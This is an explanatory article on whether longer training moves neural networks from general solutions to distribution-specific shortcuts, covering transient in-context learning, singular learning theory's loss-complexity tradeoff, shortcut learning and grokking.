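# Does longer training push AI models from general solutions to shortcuts that fit only the training distribution?

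## The question and the ideas it rests on

Out-of-distribution generalization is a trained model's ability to handle cases that differ in kind from its training examples. Longer training on the same kind of data usually makes a model better at that data, but experiments have produced conflicting results on whether it preserves, improves or erodes the ability to handle other cases. This matters for AI safety because developers deploy models in situations that training did not cover, where a model's values, like its skills, have to carry over from training.

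Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) show this worry in a small, simple experiment, described in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, on sequences of 16 pairs. Each pair is a list $x$ of eight numbers and a single number $y$, which is a weighted sum of those eight numbers plus some noise. The eight weights, which the researchers call the task, stay the same within a sequence. The network never sees them and has to predict each $y$ from the pairs before it. The tasks come from a fixed list of $M$ entries, which the researchers drew once, at random, from a bell curve.

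Two good rules exist for this problem. One is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the weights from the earlier pairs alone:

$$\hat{t} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ contain the earlier pairs and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The formula doesn't use the list, so it works equally well on a task from outside it. The other rule takes a weighted average of the $M$ listed tasks, giving the most weight to those that best match the pairs so far. It is the best possible predictor for sequences built from the list, but it does badly on a new task because it can only produce averages of listed tasks.

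With lists of 16 to 128 tasks, the networks first approximated ridge regression, then shifted to the rule that depends on the list. For the list of 64, error on new tasks was lowest at step 9,200 of 150,000 and rose afterwards. The shift lowered the error on the training tasks, which is what training minimizes. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal had already noticed the pattern in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023), writing that the model "first generalizes then memorizes". The appearance and later loss of a general solution is usually called transience.

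### Some vocabulary

The training distribution is the source of the training examples. In the experiment above, it is the list of tasks together with the procedure that generates sequences from them. The loss is a number that measures how far a model's predictions are from the right answers, and training reduces it through many small adjustments to the model's parameters. An in-distribution test uses new examples from the training distribution, while an out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses examples from a different one. Distributions can differ in many ways, so each OOD result concerns one particular change. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, for example, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) trained language models on a card game in which jacks, queens and kings all count as 10, then tested them with the same cards worth 11, 12 and 13.

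Researchers track such changes by testing checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. Testing only the final model would not show whether it never found a general solution or found one and then lost it.

Language models go through several stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then uses a smaller set of prompts with target answers and makes those answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them (for correctness, for instance), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Even when the prompts in this stage come from a fixed source, the answers the model trains on change as the model changes.

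### A fixed dataset and a fixed distribution

"Training for longer" can mean making more passes over a fixed dataset or continuing to draw fresh examples from a fixed distribution. Ordinary overfitting happens in the first case. The model learns peculiarities of the examples it has seen, and its loss on held-out examples from the same source rises while its training loss keeps falling.

Diffusion models, a type of image generator, illustrate this well because they go through a long useful phase before they start copying their training images. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains. During training, it sees real images with noise added and learns to predict the noise. On a finite set of images, the model with the lowest possible loss turns every sample into one of those images.

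In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. Image quality levelled off after about 100,000 steps, regardless of the number of training images. Copying began later, after roughly 300 steps for each image in the set, so a set twice as large took twice as long to memorize. They counted a generated image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. Held-out loss rose as training loss fell, as expected in overfitting. With 32,768 images, the two losses were still close together after 11 million steps.

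Bonnaire and colleagues found that the delay grew in proportion to the size of the training set even when they used the entire set in every update. After any given number of steps, every model had then trained on each of its images equally often, which ruled out the explanation that the delay is shorter for small sets because their images are repeated more often. They propose instead that the function the model has to fit has a smooth part, which is nearly the same for any large sample of faces, and a jagged part specific to the training images. Networks fit the smooth part first, and the jagged part takes longer to learn when there are more images.

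Not every held-out measure detects the change. In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) tracked several of these measures on another small image collection. Standard image-quality scores, which compare a batch of generated images with a batch of real ones, were almost the same against training images as against unseen ones, even as the model began to copy its training images. The loss on unseen images did reveal the change. Marion and Wu conjecture that most practical datasets are large enough that memorization would begin only after an unreasonable amount of training. If so, this form of the problem has a known test and a known remedy, more data.

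Carroll and colleagues generated 153.6 million sequences to train the regression networks and never reused one, so the networks had no examples to memorize in the ordinary sense. Held-out sequences built from the same list of tasks are statistically no different from new training sequences, so a network that comes to depend on the list gets better at both. Its loss of generality shows up only when it is tested on sequences with tasks that are not on the list.

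This can fairly be called overfitting to the $M$ tasks rather than to the sequences, and holding back a few tasks would have exposed it. But that requires knowing in advance that the list of tasks is the narrow part of the data. In a toy problem, the experimenter knows this because they designed the data that way. For a language model trained on web text, or an agent trained in a set of simulated offices, nobody has a full list of the ways in which the training distribution is narrower than the world.

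Language-model pretraining falls between the two cases, though closer to fresh data. Good text is scarce, so developers now often train on their best sources for several epochs (full passes). In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) found that held-out loss kept falling through four epochs in models of every size they trained, up to 778 million parameters, even with the least unique text per parameter. So a few repeats need not cause ordinary overfitting, at least in models of that size. But the held-out text came from the same mixture of sources as the training text, so the result doesn't show whether the models were specialising to that mixture.

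### Three meanings of overtraining

The word "overtraining" implies a point beyond which training is too long, and authors put that point in different places.

In work on pretraining, overtraining usually means training a model on more than the compute-optimal amount of data, which is the amount that gives the lowest loss when a fixed computing budget is split between model size and training text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule of thumb from the 2022 Chinchilla study as about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Developers deliberately go far past this because a small model with extra training is cheaper to run than a large one. Meta's LLaMA-3 8B had roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. Huang and colleagues checked 257 published base models (models before fine-tuning) and found that the median for conventional models was 1,040 tokens per parameter at 1 to 10 billion parameters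 and 210 at 10 to 100 billion. Overtraining in this sense is therefore normal practice, and it does not by itself mean that a model has become worse at anything. However, *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model pretrained for longer can end up worse after fine-tuning, an effect it calls "catastrophic overtraining".

In studies of small models, longer training often means training past convergence on the task, when the model already fits its training data. Models sometimes keep learning after that point. In grokking, for example, a network first memorizes the answers in its training set and only much later learns a method that solves unseen cases.

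The remaining meaning of "longer training" is training past the peak of OOD performance. Jin and colleagues found that OOD accuracy in their card game peaked early in supervised fine-tuning and then declined, while in-distribution accuracy was still rising and in-distribution test loss was still falling. They call this OOD forgetting and argue that it is not overfitting, which is correct on the usual definition. The in-distribution curves don't show the peak, so a developer without a suitable OOD test cannot know when to stop.

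These points can be far apart in a single training run. The regression network with 64 tasks passed its OOD peak in the first tenth of its training, long before it converged. A language model trained on 50 times the compute-optimal amount of data may still not have converged. A claim that overtraining harms generalization therefore means little unless its author says which point they mean.

### Shortcuts, crude and fine

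In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) used the name "shortcut learning" for a range of failures that researchers had mostly treated separately. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data from the training distribution but fails on data from elsewhere. For example, one image classifier recognised cows on grass but missed them on a beach. Another detected pneumonia in X-rays partly by identifying the hospital each scan came from, helped by a metal token visible in the image, and did surprisingly poorly on scans from new hospitals.

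In a simple demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues trained a basic network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the frame, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network learned to use position. Shape, position and even the number of white pixels (moons are smaller than stars) all give the right answer on such pictures, so testing on more pictures made the same way could not show which rule the network had learned. An overfitted rule, by contrast, fails on new pictures of the same kind. Geirhos and colleagues add that bigger datasets do not reliably remove shortcuts, since the same accidental regularities tend to persist in them.

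Most familiar examples of shortcuts are crude cues that a network picks up early. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) found that a network trained on coloured handwritten digits relied on colour at first, and that the digit itself became dominant only later. More training was able to help here because colour was an imperfect guide to the label, which left errors for the network to correct. When a cue is perfect, as position was for the stars and moons, the training loss does not push the network away from it.

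A shortcut can also be a fine adjustment that a model learns late, such as the list-dependent rule in the regression experiment. This rule meets the definition given by Geirhos and colleagues because it does better than ridge regression on the training distribution and worse outside it, but it is more elaborate than ridge regression and the model learned it second. Li and colleagues would not count it because they define shortcuts as easy to learn. The broader definition is more useful here. The distinction between crude cues and fine adjustments matters because additional training tends to reduce a model's reliance on crude, imperfect cues while giving it time to learn fine adjustments.

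Which of these happens depends partly on simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions before complex ones. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) summarises a line of theories in which networks begin with simple functions, such as linear ones, and add complexity only as far as the data require. (SGD, stochastic gradient descent, is the standard training method.) Many researchers have regarded this bias as a reason why networks generalize at all, but it favours generalization only when the general rule is the simple one. In one experiment in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), networks relied entirely on a simple but noisy feature even though every more complex feature available was a better predictor, and an extensive search over training settings did not fix the problem.

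### The three views

One view is that a model learns a general rule early and, with enough training, replaces it with a specialised one that fits the training distribution slightly better. The opposing view is that the model learns the shortcut first and continued training replaces it with a general solution, as in grokking. A third view is that the diversity of the training data decides the outcome and duration is secondary. When Carroll and colleagues trained networks on 362 or more tasks, the networks learned ridge regression, the general solution, and were still using it when training stopped.

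## The view that long training ends in specialised solutions

Training lowers a model's loss on the training distribution but does nothing to preserve its behaviour elsewhere. If a network has learned a general solution and a specialised one fits the training distribution slightly better, the network can still lower its loss by moving to the specialised solution, and with long enough training it probably will. The best support for this view comes from small experiments in which researchers knew both solutions in advance and could watch one replace the other.

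### In-context learning that fades

In-context learning is a model's ability to work out a task from examples in its input, without changes to its parameters. After this ability emerged in GPT-3, researchers mostly assumed that a model that had acquired it would keep it. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model can lose it.

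The researchers gave transformers sequences of eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth image to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth. Each of the 1,600 characters kept the same label throughout training, so a network could either find the matching character in the sequence and copy its label, or memorise which label belongs to which character (in-weights learning). Copying is the more general method because it still works when the labels change. To test for copying, the researchers randomly reassigned the labels in every test sequence, which made memorised labels useless.

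Accuracy on this test rose, peaked and then declined, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same settings found no decline because its training stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak. Singh and colleagues trained most of their networks for 50 million steps. Deeper networks lost the ability about as fast as shallow ones. The ability also faded in networks trained on token representations from Meta's LLaMA models instead of images.

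Copying was enough to label every training sequence correctly, but the loss also depends on how much probability the network puts on the right label. Singh and colleagues suggest that attention, the operation a transformer uses to look up earlier parts of its input, always puts a little weight on items that don't match. A copied answer would therefore keep some uncertainty that a memorised one can avoid.

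Later work fits this explanation. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found that the networks ended up with a hybrid of in-weights and in-context learning, not pure memorization. They also report that copying, the general solution, persisted when the example in the context matched the one to be labelled, because the narrower hybrid then no longer fit the training data better in the long run.

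L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty to the loss in proportion to the sum of the squared parameters, may prevent this decline. In the 2023 experiments, a penalty of suitable strength stopped the decline for as long as the researchers trained the networks. They infer that copying needs smaller parameters than memorising does. Penalising only the layers that probably store memorised labels also helped, but penalising only the attention layers did not. However, the regularised networks memorised few or no labels, and too strong a penalty brought the decline back.

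Researchers disagree about whether the circuits for copying and memorizing compete inside the network. Singh and colleagues found that wider networks lost in-context learning more slowly, and took this as a sign that the two circuits compete for limited space. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) treats them as largely independent and explains the change by how fast each one learns.

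None of these networks was a language model trained on ordinary text. Singh and colleagues raised the possibility that small language models trained far past the compute-optimal amount of data could lose in-context learning without their developers noticing. They suggested that two properties of natural text could explain why nobody had reported such a loss. Natural text contains many different words, and a few of them are far more common than the rest. In their experiments, data with either property delayed the decline.

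### From one ability to a general thesis

*Understanding the Transient Nature of In-Context Learning: The Window of Generalization*, a 2024 workshop paper, extended the claim to all general solutions. It studied a synthetic task with sequences drawn from a mixture of Markov chains, which are simple random processes. It concluded that any general solution is at risk if gradient descent can reach another solution that fits the training distribution better and more narrowly.

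On this view, a general solution survives long training if it is already the best fit, or if the narrower alternative is too complicated for the network to represent or too hard for training to find. The view doesn't specify how long other general solutions last before specialised ones replace them, which could be a few thousand steps or longer than anyone will ever train.

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, also saw the pattern in networks trained on a mixture of Markov chains. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports it across several kinds of task, but only with a moderate number of training tasks. With few tasks the networks memorised immediately, and with many they often generalised throughout training.

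### Two predictors with known formulas

In-context linear regression, the problem Carroll and colleagues used, is useful for finding an explanation because both solutions have exact formulas. In their setup, each $y$ is $t^\top x$ plus noise, where $t$ is one of the $M$ listed tasks. Each $x$ contains eight numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the noise has a variance of 0.125.

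The general solution is ridge regression. In its formula, $X^\top Y$ measures how each of the eight inputs has varied with $y$ so far, and the inverse of $X^\top X + \sigma^2 I$ corrects for overlap between the inputs. The $\sigma^2$ term pulls the estimate towards zero when there is little evidence. This pull has the right strength for tasks drawn from a standard normal distribution, so no predictor could do better if every sequence had a new task of this kind.

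The specialised solution has an unwieldy name, the discrete minimum mean squared error predictor, or dMMSE. It estimates the task as

$$\hat{t}_M = \frac{\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\, t_m}{\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m}, \qquad w_m = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j}\left(y_j - t_m^\top x_j\right)^2\right)$$

Here $w_m$ is the weight of the listed task $t_m$, and it falls steeply as the task's errors on the earlier pairs grow. At this noise level, if one task's total squared error is 1 larger than another's, it gets less than a fiftieth of the other's weight.

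By a rough calculation, one pair rules out about nine in ten of the wrong tasks, because the predictions of two randomly drawn tasks differ by about 4 for a typical $x$, while the noise is usually around 0.35. With 64 tasks on the list, two or three pairs usually leave only the right one. Ridge regression has to estimate eight unknown weights, and fewer than eight pairs are not enough to determine them. The two predictors therefore differ most near the start of a sequence, and Carroll and colleagues found that the networks' predictions for the third, fourth and fifth pairs contributed most to the shift from one predictor to the other.

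As the list grows, it covers the bell curve more densely and the two predictors converge. Specialising still lowers the training loss for any finite list, but by less the longer the list is.

### What the networks did

Carroll and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million parameters on task lists of different lengths, from 1 to 32,768, starting each run from the same initial parameters. With up to four tasks, the networks went almost directly to dMMSE. Transience appeared with 16 to 128 tasks. Networks with 182 and 256 tasks ended between dMMSE and ridge regression, and those with 362 or more settled on ridge regression. Within the transient range, the turn to dMMSE came later for longer lists, with OOD loss lowest at step 2,570 for 16 tasks and at step 14,700 for 128. Three smaller versions of the network behaved similarly.

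Carroll and colleagues also compared the predictions of every network at every checkpoint on one set of sequences, built from a task that was on every list. They reduced these predictions to a few main directions of variation. Along one direction, the predictions of networks in the transient range first bent towards ridge regression and later turned away towards dMMSE. This kind of analysis can produce curved paths even from random drift, so the researchers rely on the bend only because it coincides with the turn in OOD loss.

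The number of tasks at which this forgetting occurs depends on the set-up. In the earlier experiments in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, which used noisier data, the networks generalized fully and then forgot when trained on 128 to 2,048 tasks. The paper tentatively suggested that simplicity bias might be the cause. Carroll and colleagues point out that simplicity can explain why ridge regression comes first, but not why it disappears. Lower loss explains the disappearance, but not why a less accurate solution appeared at all. They propose that the balance between fit and simplicity changes during training.

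### Why the balance shifts with more data

This idea comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. The theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner, which assigns a weight to every possible parameter setting instead of adjusting a single one. Each setting $w$ starts with a weight $\varphi(w)$, called the prior. After $n$ training samples, the learner multiplies this weight by $e^{-n\ell_n(w)}$, where $\ell_n(w)$ is the average loss of that setting on the samples.

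The learner's support for a solution is the total weight of the region $U$ of settings around it:

$$Z_n(U) = \int_U e^{-n\ell_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw$$

The free energy of the region is $-\log Z_n(U)$, so lower free energy means more support.

A short argument shows what this total depends on. The best setting in the region, $u$, has weight proportional to $e^{-n\ell_n(u)}$. Its neighbours count for nearly as much if their loss is within about $1/n$ of the best, and for very little if it is much higher. The total is therefore roughly $e^{-n\ell_n(u)}$ times the volume of settings whose loss is within $1/n$ of the minimum. As the permitted margin $\varepsilon$ narrows, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$, where the exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. Putting $\varepsilon = 1/n$ and taking the negative logarithm gives

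$$F_n(U) \approx n\,\ell_n(u) + \lambda(u)\log n$$

Watanabe proved this under technical conditions, with the remaining terms growing no faster than $\log\log n$. The first term is the penalty for poor fit, and the second is the penalty for complexity.

In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) uses examples to show why $\lambda$ measures complexity. If a model has one parameter and loss $w^2$, the settings with loss below $\varepsilon$ form an interval of length $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. Two parameters that matter independently give $\lambda = 1$. But with loss $a^2b^2$, either parameter can vary freely when the other is zero, and $\lambda$ is again 1/2. The LLC is thus half the number of parameters when every parameter has to be exactly right, and less when some can vary without raising the loss.

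Now compare a general solution with a specialised one. Write $\Delta\ell$ for the amount by which the general solution's loss is higher, and $\Delta\lambda$ for the amount by which the specialised solution's LLC is higher. Then

$$F_n(\text{general}) - F_n(\text{specialised}) \approx n\,\Delta\ell - \Delta\lambda\,\log n$$

The general solution has the lower free energy as long as $n/\log n$ is below $\Delta\lambda/\Delta\ell$. Since $n$ grows much faster than $\log n$, any loss gap eventually outweighs any fixed difference in complexity.

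Take a loss gap of 0.01 per sample and an LLC gap of 50. These numbers are only for illustration.

| Samples, $n$ | Cost of the general solution's poorer fit | Cost of the specialised solution's extra complexity | Lower free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 345 | General |
| 10,000 | 100 | 461 | General |
| 54,500 | 545 | 545 | About equal |
| 200,000 | 2,000 | 610 | Specialised |

The switch comes near 54,500 samples. Halving the loss gap to 0.005 moves it to about 116,700, slightly more than double, because the complexity penalty also grows slightly with the number of samples. Doubling the LLC gap instead would have the same effect, because the switch point depends only on the ratio of the two gaps.

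This gives a prediction for each range of list lengths, and the networks followed the predicted pattern. With very few tasks, dMMSE should be both more accurate and simpler than ridge regression, so the network should learn it directly. With a moderate number, dMMSE should be more accurate but more complex, so the network should learn ridge regression first and then switch to dMMSE. Lengthening the list narrows the loss gap and adds to what dMMSE must store, and both effects delay the switch. With enough tasks, no practical training run should be long enough to reach the switch.

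The theorem's loss is the negative log likelihood, whereas Carroll and colleagues trained on squared error. If the noise is Gaussian with fixed variance, the two losses differ only by a constant factor and a constant term, so the direction of the argument stays the same.

The formula also suggests why L2 regularization might preserve a general solution permanently rather than only delay the shift to a specialised one. The complexity term grows only with $\log n$, but an L2 penalty is part of the loss, so its effect is multiplied by $n$, just as the loss gap is. If the specialised solution's larger parameters raise the penalty by more than its better fit lowers the rest of the loss, more data will not reverse the balance. Carroll and colleagues used no L2 penalty, so their networks lacked this protection.

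### Measuring complexity in a trained network

A network with millions of parameters is too complicated for anyone to calculate its LLC exactly, so researchers estimate it by disturbing the trained parameters and recording how much the loss rises:

$$\hat{\lambda} = n\beta\left(\text{average loss nearby} - \text{loss at the trained parameters}\right)$$

The factor $n\beta$ sets how strongly the procedure favours low-loss settings. Carroll and colleagues started at the trained parameters and took small training steps with random noise added, while a weak pull kept the parameters from moving too far. They ran this eight times for each network, with 4,000 steps per run, and averaged the loss over the last 1,500. If many parameters are slack, the noise can move them without raising the loss much, and the LLC estimate is low. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability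 research, notes that the LLC can distinguish models of different complexity even when their training losses are similar.

For networks trained on long lists, the LLC estimates settled at the same value as for a network given a new task in every sequence. The researchers took this value as the LLC of ridge regression. The estimates for dMMSE started below it, rose with the number of tasks and passed it at about the list length where transience begins. The loss gap between the two ideal predictors also shrank as the lists grew. The explanation requires both trends, but the crossing is more impressive because the OOD curves did not guarantee it.

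The measurements are weaker in other places. The estimated LLC of dMMSE stopped rising above 32 tasks, although longer lists should take more to store. Carroll and colleagues suspect that their networks only approximated dMMSE at that point. They could not measure the LLC of dMMSE for the longest lists because no network reached it, so the claim that it would be "much higher" there is an extrapolation. They also describe their sampling settings as a compromise, and for some of the shortest lists the samples had not fully settled.

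Most of these estimates compare different networks at the end of training. A more direct test would follow one network and look for a jump in complexity as it moves away from ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues saw a spike in the LLC near the OOD minimum for some of the shorter lists in the transient range, but the spike was faint or absent for longer ones. Complexity fell late in training in nearly all the networks, including the one with no list to memorise, which may have hidden the jump.

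### Bayesian inference and gradient descent

The main weakness of the explanation is that Watanabe's theorem is about Bayesian learners, while neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent. A Bayesian learner weights every parameter setting by its fit to the data and its prior probability. Gradient descent follows a single path downhill from its starting point, and it may never come near the setting that a Bayesian learner would weight most heavily. Levine calls it a central open question whether the geometry that governs the Bayesian case also predicts where gradient descent ends up.

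Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this and use the formula only for qualitative predictions. They reply that some unknown principle, which they call "dynamic internal model selection", probably governs gradient descent in a similar way and depends mainly on loss and the LLC. It is well established in the mathematics of dynamical systems that flat directions in a landscape affect the path of anything moving across it. They also point to earlier studies in which changes inside small networks were consistent with the Bayesian theory.

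Other work partly supports the reply. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), which extends the theory to reinforcement learning, notes that researchers have verified the theory for Bayesian learning in small models but treats its link to stochastic gradient descent as a conjecture. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) shows mathematically that a noisy form of gradient descent drifts towards regions with more slack. However, its main analysis covers movement between solutions with equally low loss, so it can't show when training will replace a simpler solution with one that fits better. Networks with non-analytic activation functions, such as the widely used ReLU, would also need a separate theory.

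The experiments depart from the Bayesian picture in at least two ways. First, real networks drift away from the general solution gradually in both the regression and character tasks, whereas a Bayesian learner would switch almost at once. In the worked example, the odds go from about $e^{41}$ to 1 in favour of the general solution at 50,000 samples to about $e^{50}$ to 1 against it at 60,000. Second, the theorem predicts that every network trained on a finite list of tasks will eventually specialise, but the networks with 362 or more tasks showed no sign of it in 150,000 steps. Carroll and colleagues considered limited capacity, too little training and a loss of flexibility late in training as explanations, but reached no firm conclusion.

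Ridge regression may also not be a stable solution. The LLC is defined for a local minimum of the loss, where no small change to the parameters lowers the loss. If a network can move from ridge regression to dMMSE while its loss falls steadily, it was never at such a minimum. Levine discusses the same problem for networks that pause at saddle points, where some small changes still lower the loss, and lists finding a suitable measure of complexity there as an open problem.

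### The general solution as an unfinished specialised one

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) gives another explanation of the same experiment, without the Bayesian theorem. It studies the regression task with kernel regression, a method that predicts by comparing a new input with the training inputs using a fixed measure of similarity. Because the measure never changes, mathematicians can work out which parts of a function the method will learn first. On this task, it learns simple polynomials before complicated ones.

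Turnbull and Simon split dMMSE into polynomial terms. The simplest term applies the average of all the listed tasks. The next important term, of degree three, estimates the task by adding up the earlier $x$ vectors, each multiplied by its $y$. With a long enough sequence, this is nearly ridge regression. The higher-degree terms depend on finer details of the list, such as its skewness, and pull each estimate towards the nearest listed task.

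A kernel learner therefore passes through a solution close to ridge regression on its way to dMMSE. Turnbull and Simon conclude that a model that generalizes on this task is "really just underfitting the memorizing solution". In their simulations with fixed-feature networks, error on new tasks was lowest after about a million samples and was rising again by ten million. These networks cannot build new internal features during training, so transience does not require two competing circuits.

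They then tested the idea on 12-layer transformers, which do learn features. Each was trained on a list of 256 tasks. The lists had the same mean and covariance and differed mainly in kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. Transformers trained on ordinary random lists generalised and then specialised. With the kurtosis reduced to 30%, they specialised later, and with no kurtosis they were still using the general solution when training ended. The best achievable loss was nearly the same for all the lists, so a difference in the loss gap does not explain the delay. The free energy account could fit these results only if dMMSE were considerably more complex for lists without kurtosis.

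Both explanations predict the same long-run outcome, since a kernel learner with unlimited data also ends at dMMSE. Carroll and colleagues treat the general solution as a separate, simpler alternative, which a stronger preference for simplicity could preserve. Turnbull and Simon instead treat it as a stage in learning the specialised solution, so keeping it means stopping early or removing the details that the later terms would fit. Their mathematics covers only linear regression with bell-curve inputs, where a general solution happens to be the low-degree part of the specialised one. They expect something similar in other forms of in-context learning but have not shown it, and they leave natural language to future work.

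## The view that long training replaces shortcuts with general solutions

In the regression experiments, the general solution came first. The order tends to reverse when a crude cue is usually right. The network then learns the cue early, and only with further training can it learn a rule that also covers the exceptions.

Suppose a cue gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question in 90% of training examples. A network that knows only the cue does best by giving the cue's answer a probability of 0.9. Its average loss is then

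$$-0.9\ln 0.9 - 0.1\ln 0.1 \approx 0.33$$

Changing the network's confidence cannot lower this figure, but learning a rule that also covers the exceptions can bring it close to zero. So can memorizing the exceptions, if the dataset is fixed. If the cue is right 99% of the time, the loss is only 0.06, so a better rule offers less improvement, and it offers none if the cue is always right.

Theory supports the claim that networks learn shortcuts first better than the claim that longer training replaces them. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied a two-layer network that receives long lists of +1s and −1s. The correct label depends on whether the first two entries differ, a rule known as XOR, but the third entry usually matches the label. They proved that the network learns the third entry first, and exponentially fast.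 If exceptions, where the third entry doesn't match the label, become vanishingly rare as the lists get longer, the network still gets nearly all of them wrong after about as much data as it would need to learn XOR without the third entry as a shortcut. The proof doesn't cover training beyond that point.

LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence for the case where exceptions make up a constant share of the data. It suggests that the network eventually learns XOR. The network also retains the cue, and separate groups of neurons end up handling XOR and the cue.

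Rarer exceptions also seem to make the shortcut easier to learn, according to measurements in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026). *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that, if the cue is common and strong enough, the network does worse than a coin flip on the exceptions after early training.

### Grokking

The best-known case of a general solution arriving late is grokking, first reported in 2022. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues explained how it happens in a small transformer that learns modular addition. The task is to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so 100 plus 20 makes 7. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right but did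 badly on the unseen pairs. After about 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

By examining the trained parameters, they found that the network turns numbers into angles. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two rotations of a circle. For each possible answer $c$ to the sum of $a$ and $b$, the network computes

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

for five different whole numbers $k$ and adds up the results. All five cosines reach their maximum together only at the right answer. At wrong answers they partly cancel.

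Nanda and colleagues used this to track the two solutions separately. They removed the five frequencies from the network's output to measure how much it relied on memorized answers, and kept only those frequencies to measure how well the general method worked by itself. The network memorized the training pairs in the first 1,400 epochs. From then until epoch 9,400 it gradually built the general method, although its loss on unseen pairs barely changed. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000 the memorized answers faded and the loss on unseen pairs fell suddenly. The general method was therefore largely in place before it noticeably improved results on unseen pairs.

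Weight decay drives the change. It shrinks all the parameters slightly at every step, so a parameter stays large only if it keeps helping to reduce the loss. It acts much like the L2 penalty that preserved in-context learning in the experiments by Singh and colleagues. Both solutions fit the training pairs, but the memorized one needs larger parameters, so weight decay gradually removes it once the general one exists. With less weight decay, the networks took much longer to generalize, and with no regularization they never did.

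Grokking does not happen reliably. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, and only 168 grokked.

It is also limited evidence about OOD behaviour, because the unseen pairs come from the same distribution as the training pairs. The network is recovering from ordinary overfitting. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023) addresses the question more directly by testing whether transformers learn rules based on grammatical structure or only on surface patterns. In English, for example, turning a statement into a question means moving the main clause's auxiliary verb, which is often but not always the first auxiliary in the sentence. Accuracy on sentences with new structures kept rising long after accuracy on the training distribution had levelled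 off. On datasets where earlier studies had reported accuracy below 20%, longer training alone raised the average to 80%.

### Why the simple loss-complexity tradeoff does not cover grokking

The free energy formula explained why a network might move from a simple solution to a more complex one that fits better. Grokking goes in the other direction, from a complex solution to a simpler one that fits the training data about equally well. With equal losses, the fit terms cancel and leave

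$$F_n(\text{memorized}) - F_n(\text{general}) \approx \Delta\lambda\,\log n$$

where $\Delta\lambda$ is the amount by which the memorized solution's LLC is higher. This is positive for any dataset of more than one example. The formula thus favours the general solution from the start and gives no reason for the network to memorize first.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this gap and note that the smaller terms they left out of the formula could fill it. If these terms give the memorized solution a fixed advantage $c$, the difference becomes $\Delta\lambda\log n - c$, and the general solution takes over only when $n$ exceeds $e^{c/\Delta\lambda}$. But $n$ is the number of training examples, which doesn't change while a network groks, so even the fuller formula describes the effect of more data, not of more passes over the same data.

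Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, separate which solution a Bayesian learner would prefer from when the network moves to it. They use the local learning coefficient (LLC) to determine the preferred solution among several with nearly zero loss, and attribute the timing to the optimiser. In 100 runs on addition modulo 53, the estimated LLC rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen pairs climbed. They computed the LLC estimate from training data alone, so it may be a useful warning that a network is changing its solution.

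Nobody can yet use these quantities to predict how long the change will take. Lakkapragada tested a formula from chemistry that links the delay to the drop in free energy. The fit was weak for modular addition, and the results on a second problem were inconclusive.

Weight decay gives a simpler explanation of why the change goes in this direction. If the penalty for large parameters counts as part of the loss, the general solution has the lower total loss, and the network is still reducing that total when it groks. As in the regression experiments, long training moves the network towards whatever scores better on the training objective, but in modular addition that is the general solution.

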